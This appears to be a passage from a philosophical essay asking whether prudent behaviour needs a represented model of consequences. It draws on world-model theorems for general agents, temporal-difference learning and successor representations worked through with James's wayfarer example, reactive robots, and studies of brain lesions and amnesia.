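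Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the slogan by changing what it means to have a model. They consider an agent and an environment that, from suitable starting states, stay within acceptable bounds indefinitely. An observer can then interpret each inner state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it. If a thermostat is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, the observer can interpret "on" as a belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently as new input arrives, like those of a careful reasoner who may forget things.

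Their theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and they see little reason to take that belief seriously. A detective's inner states change with every clue, but the theorem applies equally to the detective and the doorstop, and on this account the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a prudent creature needs a store of consequences, because a creature without one would satisfy it too.

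### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a result much closer to the slogan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" so loosely that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly, as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, accurate to within a stated error.

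The environment in their theorem has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can see the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. Its policy takes the history so far and a goal, and returns one definite action.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of subgoals. Finally, a goal can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A robot that usually picks the better option must be sensitive to how likely each is to work.

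The theorem also applies to imperfect agents. An agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent is built or trained.

It also differs from older representation theorems, which assign beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices fit certain axioms. Richens and colleagues point out that one might assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random and need not have learned anything. They want instead to recover the environment's actual probabilities from the agent's choices.

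### How either-or choices give away the odds

Suppose a vending machine delivers a can 30% of the time when someone presses its button, and an experimenter wants to recover this number from an agent's policy. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left hand, press the button ten times and get at most k cans, or raise its right hand, press ten times and get more than k. Once it raises one hand, the other option is ruled out and it can only keep returning to the machine and pressing, so its chance of success depends entirely on the machine. The hand it raises therefore shows which result the policy favours.

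An agent that always picks the more likely result raises its right hand when k is 0, 1 or 2. At k = 2, for example, the chance of more than two cans is about 62%. At k = 3 it switches to its left hand, because the chance of at most three cans is about 65%. The experimenter therefore estimates the probability as 3 out of 10, or 0.3. A less reliable agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

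Each try adds two subgoals, one for getting to the machine and pressing and one for what comes out. Raising a hand adds another, so a goal of depth n allows (n − 1)/2 tries. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101, the agent has 50 tries. If δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. For a perfect agent, the bound equals the standard error of an estimate made by pressing the button 50 times and counting the cans. The policy therefore contains roughly as much information about the machine as 50 real tries.

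| True probability P | Largest error, n = 101, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, n = 101, δ = 0.9 | Largest error, n = 1,001, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.224 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.014 |

The last column is for an agent that may do only a tenth as well as the best possible one. If it does that well on goals about ten times as deep, its policy determines the probabilities about as precisely as the better agent's does. Modest competence on very long tasks can therefore imply about as much knowledge as reliability on short ones.

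The bottom row matters more for prudence. At P = 0.01, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An event with this probability has about a 61% chance of never happening in 50 tries, so a perfect agent bets that it won't happen, just as it would if the event were impossible. The agent would switch its bet only at 69 tries, which requires goals of depth 139. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals or some rate of failure may not need to learn about rare transitions. But prudence is often about rare and very bad harms, like James's rattlesnake bite. An agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still treat such a harm as impossible, because the standard measures only how often the agent succeeds, regardless of how bad a failure would be.

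### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of random behaviour 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to query each agent's policy.

The average error fell as the agents gained experience. With goals of depth 100, it was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about δ, but the procedure still worked as long as the average failure rate was low. This suggests that the theorem's worst-case condition is stricter than necessary in practice, at least in small worlds.

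However, the agents were model-based. Each learned a world model from its training records and planned with it, although the procedure had access only to the resulting policy. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model known to be there, but not that an agent trained without a model ends up with one. That is the surprising part of the claim, and for now it depends on the proof. Deeper goals also soon stopped helping much. For the best-trained agents, the error was 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600, probably because the procedure was by then reproducing mistakes in the agents' own models.

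### Agents judged only by the next step

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero, so the first theorem implies nothing about agents whose goals have a single part. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about agents judged only by what happens at the next step. Nobody can work out any of the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect.

This is because a next-step agent only has to know which action is best. Suppose someone has two keys and one try at a door. She picks the first key whether the keys work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. The agent still needs to know how its actions rank for each result it might be asked to produce, but that ranking doesn't show how often any result will happen.

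Judging an agent only by the next step limits which results count, whereas having it act on present inputs alone limits what it receives. An agent that receives only present inputs can still be given a goal with a hundred parts, and an agent with a perfect record of its past can be judged only on the next second.

### Agents that randomize or cannot see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two assumptions of the first theorem, one of which is that the agent always gives a definite answer. An agent that tossed a coin at every either-or goal would get at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would carry no information. He therefore requires δ to be below one half. The agent must then choose an option more than half the time when it is much more likely to succeed, and the experimenter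 looks for the point where the preference switches. The result is less precise. With 50 tries, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, his bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

The other assumption is that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same to the agent, and he admits that this is counterintuitive. The result still holds because the goals concern the real states and have no time limit. An agent that acts at random will sooner or later press the button while standing at the vending machine, and then do so again, though it may not be able to tell that it has achieved its goal. After its first move, the agent cannot do better than acting at random, so only the first move requires any knowledge.

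Cifuentes notes that the conclusion fails for goals about what the agent observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing can pursue those goals perfectly without knowing anything about the world. The conclusion might also fail if slow success counted for less. Another limitation is that the theorem assumes the blind agent is competent and doesn't explain how it could be. An agent that never saw anything useful could not have learned the odds by watching, so a designer or an earlier period of training would have to supply them.

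His last result applies to less versatile agents. For any one probability, the original proof uses a modest number of either-or goals, but each goal combines all the orders in which a given number of tries can succeed. Cifuentes uses goals with just two alternatives, such as one success or several failures in a row. If the true probability of success is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (17%). These two choices place the probability between about 0.188 and 0.204. As the goal depth n increases, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

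### One distant goal

All these results apply only to agents that can handle many goals. An agent with only one goal may encode no model at all, however far away that goal is.

An agent starts at the left end of a corridor of eleven cells, with an exit at the right end. At each step it tries to move one cell left or right, and it stays where it is if the attempt fails. It needs about 11 attempts on average to get out if 90% of attempts succeed, and 50 if 20% succeed. In both cases the best policy is "always go right", whether the agent has to leave as soon as possible or just at some point, so nobody could work out from the policy how often attempts succeed.

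Making the corridor ten thousand cells long would not change this, because depth counts subgoals, not time, and reaching a distant exit still has depth 1. Much prudent behaviour may also have depth 1. A young squirrel that buries nuts before its first winter has one standing task in autumn, and its routine could be right without containing any information about how often buried nuts survive.

The odds matter once the agent has a choice to make. Cifuentes gives the example of five positions in a row, where a further step outwards from either end leads back to the middle. The goal is to reach either end and then be in the middle at the very next step. An agent that always goes in one direction succeeds with the probability that a single step in that direction works, so a perfect agent's choice shows which kind of step is more reliable. Determining the actual probabilities takes many comparisons.

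Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how animals came to have world models. An animal that had to get either-or navigation tasks right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, would need a model, and biologists would not have to appeal to special pressures such as a complicated social life. This is plausible for animals that face many such choices with varying odds. Whether a species does depends on its habitat, and an animal with a few fixed tasks could manage with something more like the corridor policy.

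Handling changes to the environment takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues describe an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024), which states that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In a building where the alarm and the sprinklers always come on at the same instant, an agent could predict both perfectly and achieve any goal without knowing whether the alarm sets off the sprinklers or the sprinklers set off the alarm. But it would need to know this if someone disconnected the alarm.

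### Encoding a model and using one

In all the recovery procedures, the experimenter looks only at the agent's first move. At that point the agent has a starting state and a goal but no record of earlier moments, so anything the experimenter learns must already be in the policy. An agent with no memory of the last minute can therefore still hold detailed information about what its actions do. The goals in the proof also require very little memory later on. The agent has to know that its first move is over, but it doesn't have to count cans.

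Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes only that an agent encodes this information, not that the agent uses it. Suppose a clerk has a printed table, worked out by somebody else, that lists the best first move for every starting state and every goal used in the proof, along with directions from each state to every other. The clerk looks up each move and makes it. An experimenter could recover the vending machine's odds from these moves, but the clerk never predicts what the machine will do or compares options. In the terms used here, the clerk and the table together form a reflex system that encodes a world model.

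The proof needs only a small fraction of the possible goals. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 either-or goals for each combination, a table of 100,000 lines would be enough for any one starting state, and a computer could store that easily. The total number of goals, however, grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent of reasonable size that could handle all of them would have to work out most of its answers from something more compact, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to suspect that very versatile agents use their models.

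The same distinction applies to the claim by Richens and colleagues that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. A model-free agent is trained without being given a world model or explicitly built to learn one, and it may store only cached values. The theorem implies that if this training produces an agent competent at enough goals, the agent's policy will encode a model anyway. It doesn't imply that the training must fail.

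Richens and colleagues also write that such an agent must have *learned* its model, but their proof has no premise about where the information came from. A programmer or natural selection could have supplied it. The theorem therefore supports a version of James's view, that broad competence requires stored knowledge of what leads to what, but not his further claim that this knowledge must come from the creature's own past.

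Poor performance also doesn't prove that an agent lacks a world model, because the agent might have an accurate one but plan so badly with it that its choices reveal very little. Richens and colleagues accept that their procedure could miss such a model where a direct search of the agent's internal activity might find it. To learn whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to alter the part that seems to hold its predictions and check whether its choices change to match, as they have done with some game-playing networks trained without a planner.

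## Machines and learning rules that work without a model

James held that a creature with no representations of distant goods and evils cannot be prudent. A single machine that reliably avoids a remote harm without representing it would refute this, at least for prudent behaviour. Many machines work without a world model, but most of what they do doesn't bear on his claim, because James already allowed that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres steers round obstacles and tends to act in ways that keep it alive. A counterexample has to do something he thought that frog could not do, such as giving up comfort now to avoid an illness later.

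### Four kinds of agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish four basic kinds of agent program in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. One kind, the *simple reflex agent*, chooses its action from its current input alone. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt. If the square is clean, it moves right from A or left from B. People have rules like this too. Some are inborn, such as blinking when something approaches the eye, and some are learned, such as braking when the car in front brakes.

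A *model-based reflex agent* also keeps an estimate of the parts of the world it can't currently sense, and applies its if-then rules to that estimate. A *goal-based agent* has a description of the situation it should bring about and looks for actions that lead there. A *utility-based agent* scores outcomes by how desirable they are, so it can weigh them against each other and take into account how likely each one is.

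James's tired wayfarer, who comes to damp ground under a maple on a hot day, could be any of these agents. As a simple reflex agent, he lies down because he is tired and the ground is soft. As a model-based reflex agent, he remembers this morning's rain, infers that the ground is wet under its dry leaves, and follows a rule against lying on wet ground. As a goal-based agent who wants to reach an inn by dark, he may work out that a nap would make him late. As a utility-based agent, he weighs an hour's rest against the chance of rheumatism. This last case is closest to what James meant by weighing one motive against another.

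The name "model-based reflex agent" is slightly misleading, because the agent uses its model to work out the current state of the world but doesn't compare the outcomes of its available actions. It is still a reflex system in the sense used here.

Russell and Norvig also describe a table-driven agent. Like the clerk with the printed table, it looks up each action, but it does so using the whole sequence of everything it has ever sensed. With the right table, it would do whatever its designer wanted, including everything a prudent person would do. So no outward behaviour logically requires represented consequences. Such a table is impractical, though, because one for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms.

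### Robots made of layered reactions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to find out how much a robot could do with a few simple reactions. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described a series of mobile robots that ran without supervision in ordinary offices. The robots had no central module that held a model of the office and decided what to do next.

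Each layer of such a robot connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. All the layers run at once. Some connections can override a module's normal input or suppress its output, and this wiring determines which behaviour the robot carries out. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) imagines a robot that collects drink cans. The module that moves its hand takes over as soon as the robot's view stops moving and contains a streak of red. To an observer, a robot like this seems to choose between goals, although it never predicts the results of its behaviours.

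Brooks's position was less extreme than his title. A historical review with almost the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected explicit goals and the traditional representations of artificial intelligence, but allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world". In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks says that later work in the same style used expectations, plans and learning, though not in the traditional way. His robots are good evidence that a machine can move about an office without a central model, but he did not present them as evidence that machines never need one.

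Kirsh accepts that present cues can control a great deal. In a jigsaw, whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, and placing one piece correctly never spoils a later move, so the player doesn't need to look ahead and can settle any doubt by trying the piece. Kirsh generalises that present cues are enough when they are plentiful and following them has no "irreversibly bad downstream effects".

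Much of ordinary life does not meet this condition. Kirsh's examples include predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against dangers that are out of sight, following a new recipe, and working out how much paper a parcel needs. Even making tea for guests starts with counting them and finding enough cups, although Brooks-style reactions could handle the pouring. He thinks prudent choice is especially difficult for a reactive machine, because the present situation may suggest several possible futures that call for different actions. He finds it hard to see how a creature could weigh these futures without concepts, by which he means representations that it can combine and apply in new contexts.

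Kirsh also doubts that a few competing drives could manage a complicated set of desires. In what he calls the refrigerator model, a robot opens the door and picks from whatever is there according to its strongest want. Kirsh says he would choose a voucher for a five-course lunch over an unappetising breakfast, even though the voucher does nothing for his hunger now.

But Kirsh allows an exception, which he doesn't explore much. When an action depends on more than its immediate surroundings, he says, a creature must reason, call on memories or ask for advice, unless it is already "pre-tuned to the future". A designer could do the tuning, but would then have foreseen the consequences on the machine's behalf. Kirsh objects similarly to machines with a ready-made fix for every failure, because the designer used concepts and then hid them in the finished product. A better counterexample to James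 would be a creature that tunes itself, without anyone representing the remote harm at any stage.

### When the present scene is enough

Before looking for such a creature, we need to know when an agent that uses only its present input is at a disadvantage simply because it forgets. Suppose the current observation contains everything relevant to what will happen next and what reward it will bring. Two walkers who reach the same spot by different roads then have the same options with the same odds, so the same choice is best for both, and neither gains by remembering the road. In such an environment, some policy that uses only the current observation does as well as any that uses the whole history.

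This conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Zhu notes that if time is limited, the best action may depend on how much has passed, so the agent's input must include a clock. Memory also helps in an unfamiliar environment, even if nothing is hidden. Russell and Norvig's example is a new video game that shows its entire state on the screen. The player still has to learn what the buttons do, and couldn't do so if they forgot each press immediately.

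An action can have important later effects even when the agent sees its present situation completely. A chess position, for example, shows almost everything a player needs, but one bad move can lose the game twenty moves later. Engineers have trained networks to play strong chess from single positions without a search program, so an agent can evidently make moves that help it much later without having memory.

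Forgetting does matter when something relevant drops out of sight. The standard test is the T-maze, a corridor with a junction at the end. In the version in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), the first cell shows the agent whether the reward is up or down at the junction, and later cells give no further hint. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one costs 0.1. A present-input agent receives the same observation at the junction in both cases, so any rule it follows for turning is right half the time:

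0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 1.95

An agent that remembers the cue gets 4. A perfect world model would not help the forgetful agent, because the agent could know what each turn leads to in each version of the maze and still not know which version it was in.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) trained simulated agents in a similar maze, where the cue was an object in a separate room. An agent with perfect memory looked at the object and then went straight to the matching one. An agent with a 40% chance of losing the memory learned to collect more observations of the object, and one with a 70% chance went back to check. The agent with no memory skipped the room and guessed, which was sensible because it could not have kept anything it learned there.

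Remembering a cue with two possibilities takes only one bit. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), most of the networks that learned to copy an expert in the T-maze kept exactly one bit. But in corridors of 40 to 80 cells, only three to six of every eight networks learned to retain a one-bit cue, and none learned to retain a two-bit cue.

These networks keep a record of a sign, not of a consequence. An agent can follow the rule "turn the way the sign pointed" without storing anything about what follows a wrong turn. The record can also be outside the agent. If the corridor had two lanes, a present-input agent could move into the upper lane on seeing "up", stay in whichever lane it was in, and turn up at the junction if it was in the upper one. Its position would serve as its memory, much like the glasses that Facchin's bartenders line up.

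Chance can sometimes also replace memory. Suppose Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner loses its location sensor and always moves left when the floor is clean. If it starts on the left-hand square, it will push against the wall for ever. If it instead tosses a coin to choose its direction, it reaches the other square in two tries on average. This works because a wrong move wastes only a little time, as Kirsh's condition requires. In the T-maze, tossing a coin doesn't help because the wrong turn is final.

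James's wayfarer has nothing to remember in this sense, because he can already sense the heat, his tiredness and the damp ground. He can't sense the illness because it hasn't happened yet, so the question is whether he could avoid it using only what he senses under the tree.

### How a learner comes to avoid the damp ground

We can give the wayfarer's choice some numbers. Lying down brings comfort worth +2. It leads to damp clothes, then to a chill, and then to an illness worth −10, three steps after he lay down. Walking on costs 1, and nothing further follows. The discount is 0.9 a step, which means that a reward one step away counts for 90% of the same reward now. Resting is therefore worth:

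2 + 0.9³ × (−10) = 2 − 7.29 = −5.29

Walking on is worth −1, so he should walk on. A planner who knew the whole chain of events could do this sum under the tree.

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in general form in 1988, gets to the same number without storing the chain. The learner keeps a value for each action at the maple and for each later stage. After each step, it revises the value for the action or stage it has just left:

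new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + 0.9 × value of what came next − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better or worse things now look than the old value predicted. The learner must remember the previous step to revise the value, but it needs only the current scene to choose an action. If the learning rate is 1, the old value cancels out, and the new value is the reward plus 0.9 times the value of what came next.

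Suppose every value starts at zero, the wayfarer happens to try resting first, and from then on he takes whichever action has the higher value. This is what he has stored after each visit:

| Visit | Resting | Damp clothes | Chill | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| 3 | 2 | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |
| 4 | −5.29 | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

On the first visit, he enjoys the rest and later falls ill, but the illness changes only its own value. Resting still looks good. On the second visit, the chill leads to a stage now worth −10, so its value becomes 0.9 × (−10) = −9. On the third, the damp clothes lead to a chill worth −9, and their value becomes −8.1. The value of resting finally changes on the fourth visit, as soon as he has lain down and his clothes are damp:

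2 + 0.9 × (−8.1) = −5.29

This comes too late to prevent the fourth illness. On the fifth visit, he compares the value of resting, −5.29, with the value of walking on, which is 0 because he hasn't tried it, and walks on. The value of walking on then falls to −1, which is still much better than −5.29, so he keeps walking past the maple.

He now avoids a remote harm that he doesn't represent. At the maple he uses only two numbers, −5.29 and −1. An immediate sting worth −5.29 would have given resting the same value, so he can't tell from that value that the harm is an illness or that it comes later. We could erase the values for the damp clothes, the chill and the illness without changing what he does at the tree. If we also replaced the remaining two numbers with the rule "at the maple, walk on", he would be a simple reflex agent and would still avoid rheumatism.

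The learner therefore shows that an agent can avoid distant evils without representing them. It doesn't show that an agent can do so without any store of past experience, because its cached values are such a store. The learner also deliberates in the ordinary sense, since it compares its options before acting, but it compares only how well they have turned out, not what they lead to.

The same rule is a partial answer to Kirsh's point about branching futures. Suppose resting on damp ground leads to illness only half the time. A learner with a small learning rate averages over many visits, and its value for resting settles near 2 − 3.645 = −1.645. It still walks on, and would do so as long as the chance of illness was above about 41%. The value reflects both possible outcomes, although the learner has no concept of either. But the learner would fail with Kirsh's lunch voucher the first time,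 because it could not work out from the words on the voucher that it was valuable. It could learn this by exchanging some vouchers.

Learning this way is also slow. James's child needed only one burn, but this wayfarer needs four illnesses, even with an unrealistically fast learning rate of 1. With a rate of 0.5, the value of resting doesn't drop below zero until the sixth visit. A learner can make one illness enough by keeping a short record of its latest steps and revising all their values when the harm arrives. This takes extra memory during learning but none when choosing. Neither version can learn from a harm that kills it the first time, unless it trains somewhere death isn't final, such as in a simulation.

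### A cure for the illness

Suppose someone discovers a cure that makes the illness harmless. A planner who hears of it finds that resting is now worth 2 and lies down on his next visit. The temporal-difference learner's value for resting is cached, so it stays at −5.29.

New experience would correct the value, but the learner avoids the action that would provide it. If it always takes the better-looking option, it will always walk past the maple. For this reason, engineers often make such agents occasionally try an action that looks worse. A wayfarer who rested at random on one visit in ten would need four rests to correct the value, because the increase has to pass back one step at a time, as the decrease did. Those four rests would take about forty visits on average. Catching the illness from another traveller and finding it harmless would save only one of them.

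This is why outcome devaluation can separate planning from cached values. Psychologists who use it on animals usually make an outcome worse instead of better, but the reasoning is the same. Before the change, the planner and the learner both walk past the maple every time, so we can't tell them apart by watching them. The test has to come after the change but before the agent experiences the new result of acting, because after enough experience the two will behave alike again.

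Even then, an agent could pass without planning. Suppose a wayfarer sometimes carried medicine while he was learning and could see whether it was in his pack. He would have one cached value for resting with medicine and another for resting without it. If we put medicine in his pack today, he would lie down at once, but only by looking up the other value. The test therefore needs a change for which the agent has no cached value.

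Agents can also combine the two methods. One might use a world model overnight to simulate visits to the maple and update its cached values. If it hears of the cure in the evening, it will rest the next day, even though it only looks up a cached value under the tree. The change in behaviour would then show that the agent used a model at some point after the news, but not that it was planning when it chose. James's picture of a walker whose memories wake as he lies on the ground does not allow for an agent that does all its foreseeing beforehand.

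### Storing what follows without the route

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, falls between cached values and planning. For each action, the agent stores how much it can expect to encounter every later situation, with encounters further in the future counting for less. It separately stores what each situation is worth. For resting under the maple, the two lists look like this:

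| Situation | Expected encounters after choosing to rest | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Resting itself | 1 | 2 |
| Damp clothes | 0.9 | 0 |
| Chill | 0.81 | 0 |
| Illness | 0.729 | −10 |

Multiplying each pair of numbers and adding the results gives 2 − 7.29 = −5.29, the same value as before. The agent learns the expected encounters with a temporal-difference rule that counts situations instead of rewards. With a learning rate of 1, the agent also needs four visits to connect resting with the illness.

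When the cure arrives, the agent changes the worth of the illness from −10 to 0, so the next time it evaluates resting it gets 2. It lies down on the next visit, as the planner does, but without tracing the events from the damp ground to the illness.

A change of route is harder for the agent with a successor representation. Suppose the illness is as bad as ever, but the wayfarer has started carrying spare clothes. One evening he gets caught in the rain, changes, and doesn't catch a chill. A planner can combine the fact that resting leads to damp clothes with the fact that damp clothes no longer lead to a chill, so he can rest at the maple next time. The agent with a successor representation learns from the rainy evening that illness no longer follows damp clothes. But its separate list for resting still contains 0.729 of an illness, so it walks on. It would have to rest again to correct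 that list.

| What the agent has | After learning that the illness is harmless | After learning elsewhere that damp clothes no longer cause a chill |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Walks on | Walks on |
| Successor representation | Rests at once | Walks on |
| World model used for planning | Rests at once | Rests at once |

The successor representation also fails to adapt to some changes in reward, because the expected future visits it lists depend on how the agent has behaved. Suppose anyone in damp clothes can dry off at a cottage near the maple, but the owner used to charge so much that the wayfarer never went. If the owner stops charging, it becomes an excellent plan to rest and then go to the cottage. But the list for resting contains no expected visits to the cottage, so the new price doesn't change the value calculated for resting.

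The stored numbers also combine how likely an outcome is with how soon it would come. The 0.729 for illness could mean certain illness three steps later, or an 81% chance of illness at the next step, since 0.9 × 0.81 is also 0.729. Someone with the agent's lists for every situation could compare them to work out which was true. The agent can choose an action without doing this, so it is another system that encodes more about the world than it uses.

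The successor representation seems to represent consequences, because news about an absent outcome changes one of its stored numbers and the agent's choice changes accordingly. The cached value of resting doesn't respond to such news. So an animal that passes an outcome devaluation test has probably stored something about what its action leads to, but it may not be able to trace the steps in between. Experimenters have to change the route as well as the reward to find out whether it can.

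### Is learned caution prudence?

The wayfarer with cached values behaves prudently, but it is less clear that he has prudence. One reason to think he does is that the later harm affects his choice in proportion to its size. If the illness had been worth only −3, resting would have been worth 2 − 2.187 = −0.187, and he would have learned to lie down. His cached values give the illness exactly the weight set by the discount, as a planner with the same discount would.

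That may not be the right weight, though. With a discount of 0.6 instead of 0.9, resting is worth 2 − 2.16 = −0.16, which is better than walking on, so the learner would lie down and fall ill every time. A planner with the same discount would do the same even though it would foresee the illness, so representing a consequence doesn't guarantee that an agent gives it enough weight. If a discount of 0.9 is about right, the learner that uses it acts more prudently than a planner that uses 0.6, even though the learner represents nothing.

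People do prudent things without thinking about the harm they avoid, so the learner might count as prudent even though it doesn't have the illness in mind. A driver who fastens her seat belt every morning may not have thought about a crash for years, and hardly anyone would call her imprudent for that. Unlike the learner, though, she could think about the harm. If she heard that her model of belt jams and traps people in their cars, she would probably reconsider before she had ever been trapped. The learner has the same kind of habit but can revise it only by getting ill, or failing to get ill, several more times.

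It therefore seems better to ask what can change a creature's caution than what passes through its mind when it acts. A squirrel's inborn tendency to bury nuts changes only over generations. A learner with cached values can change within its lifetime, but only by experiencing the consequences again. A learner with a successor representation can also respond to new information about how good or bad a familiar outcome is. One that plans with a world model can respond to new information about what leads to what as well.

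All four can act prudently while their surroundings stay the same. James's requirement is much more plausible when a creature's circumstances change or when a harm would kill it. A wayfarer with only cached values can't learn from his own experience to avoid a fatal illness, but a planner who knows what damp ground leads to can avoid it the first time.

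## Brain lesions and memory loss

A simulated learner's cached values are easy to erase because they are numbers in a list. In animals and people, surgery and accidents destroy tissue that may support several kinds of memory at once. We can therefore learn little about James's claim from a lesion until we know which kind of memory it damaged and what survived that could serve the same function.

### Animals without their hemispheres

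Carp, as well as the frogs that ate flies, led James to revise Meynert's scheme. He reports observations by the French physiologist Vulpian, who had removed the carp's hemispheres. Three days after the operation, one carp bit a knot on the end of a string and held on so tightly that her head came out of the water. Later she no longer snapped at the knot, and if someone brought it near, she swam backwards before it touched her mouth.

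This observation seems to count against James's earlier example of the fish that go straight back to the hook. Vulpian's carp had no hemispheres, yet it seems to have learned from one bad experience, and it retreated in advance, as the child does from the candle. This is only one fish, and it may just have become warier as it recovered. If it did learn, a low cached value for biting the knot would explain its retreat without requiring any idea of what had happened last time, though that value would have to be stored outside the hemispheres.

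The physiologist Max Schrader made similar observations on pigeons. They were drowsy for three or four days after the operation, then walked about the room tirelessly. If he shook their perch, they flew to a better one, and they chose a table over a bar even when the table was several metres further away. A pigeon on the back of a chair flew first to the seat and then to the floor. It looks as if the pigeon used the seat as a means of reaching the floor, but a preference for broad surfaces and short drops would produce the same route.

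However, these pigeons treated a cat, a stone and another pigeon alike, and mothers ignored their young. The whistle that used to bring the birds hurrying to be fed no longer worked. Pigeons have to learn what the whistle means, so the operation had destroyed some learned values, or the birds' access to them, as well as inborn reactions such as fear of predators. It had spared the ability to steer and to choose a perch.

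James was cautious about drawing conclusions from such operations. He noted that the animals might have acquired some of their reactions after the injury, and that one critic, Munk, insisted Schrader must have left microscopic pieces of the visual area behind. He also thought the results would not apply to monkeys and people, where damage to the motor cortex causes real paralysis.

In 1973, Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed most of the forebrain from rats and rewarded simple movements with electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a deep brain structure they had spared. The rats still learned to make the rewarded movements. So learning from reward doesn't require a cortex, though the experiment doesn't show that these rats foresaw anything.

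James's earlier view was compatible with a result like this. He concluded that any nervous centre that could remember a sensation it had preferred, and the movement that led to it, might come to desire the movement as a means to that sensation. He thought even the spinal cord might have a little of this ability.

### People who cannot imagine tomorrow

Some people with brain damage have lost a much more specific kind of memory. A motorcycle accident damaged much of K.C.'s brain, including the hippocampus, a temporal lobe structure that people need to remember particular events. Afterwards he could not recall any episode from his life in detail. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, K.C. was silent for 15 seconds, then said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as blank, like being told to fetch a chair from an empty room.

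K.C. could not remember or imagine episodes from his own life. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) measured his delay discounting, which is how much less a reward is worth to someone because it comes later. His discounting was within the range of healthy people's, which suggests that prudence does not require remembered or imagined episodes.

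In *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) repeated the test with K.C. and five other people with amnesia, and compared them with 20 healthy people. All six people with amnesia had trouble imagining future events in detail. Participants chose between a smaller hypothetical sum now and a larger one, either $100 or $2,000, after a delay of a week to ten years.

Suppose the later reward is $2,000 in a year. The participant first chooses between that and $1,000 now. If she prefers to wait, the immediate offer rises to $1,500. If she then takes the immediate offer, it falls to $1,250, and each later adjustment is half the size of the one before. Six choices are enough to find, to within about $16, the immediate sum she considers as good as $2,000 in a year. Each participant made 84 choices, six for each combination of two amounts and seven delays.

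Kwan then combined each person's results for all the delays into one score per amount. The table gives these scores in standard deviations above or below the healthy average, and a positive score means greater patience. The last column comes from a later experiment on imagining future events, in which a positive score means that imagining them increased patience more than it did in the average healthy person.

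| Person | Patience for $100 | Patience for $2,000 | Effect of imagining future events |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | 0.02 | 0.34 | −1.76 |
| D.A. | 0.84 | 0.18 | −0.93 |
| D.G. | −0.31 | −0.55 | 0.66 |
| L.D. | −0.57 | 0.69 | −0.49 |
| B.L. | 0.00 | −0.08 | 1.20 |
| S.N. | −0.66 | −0.35 | −0.59 |

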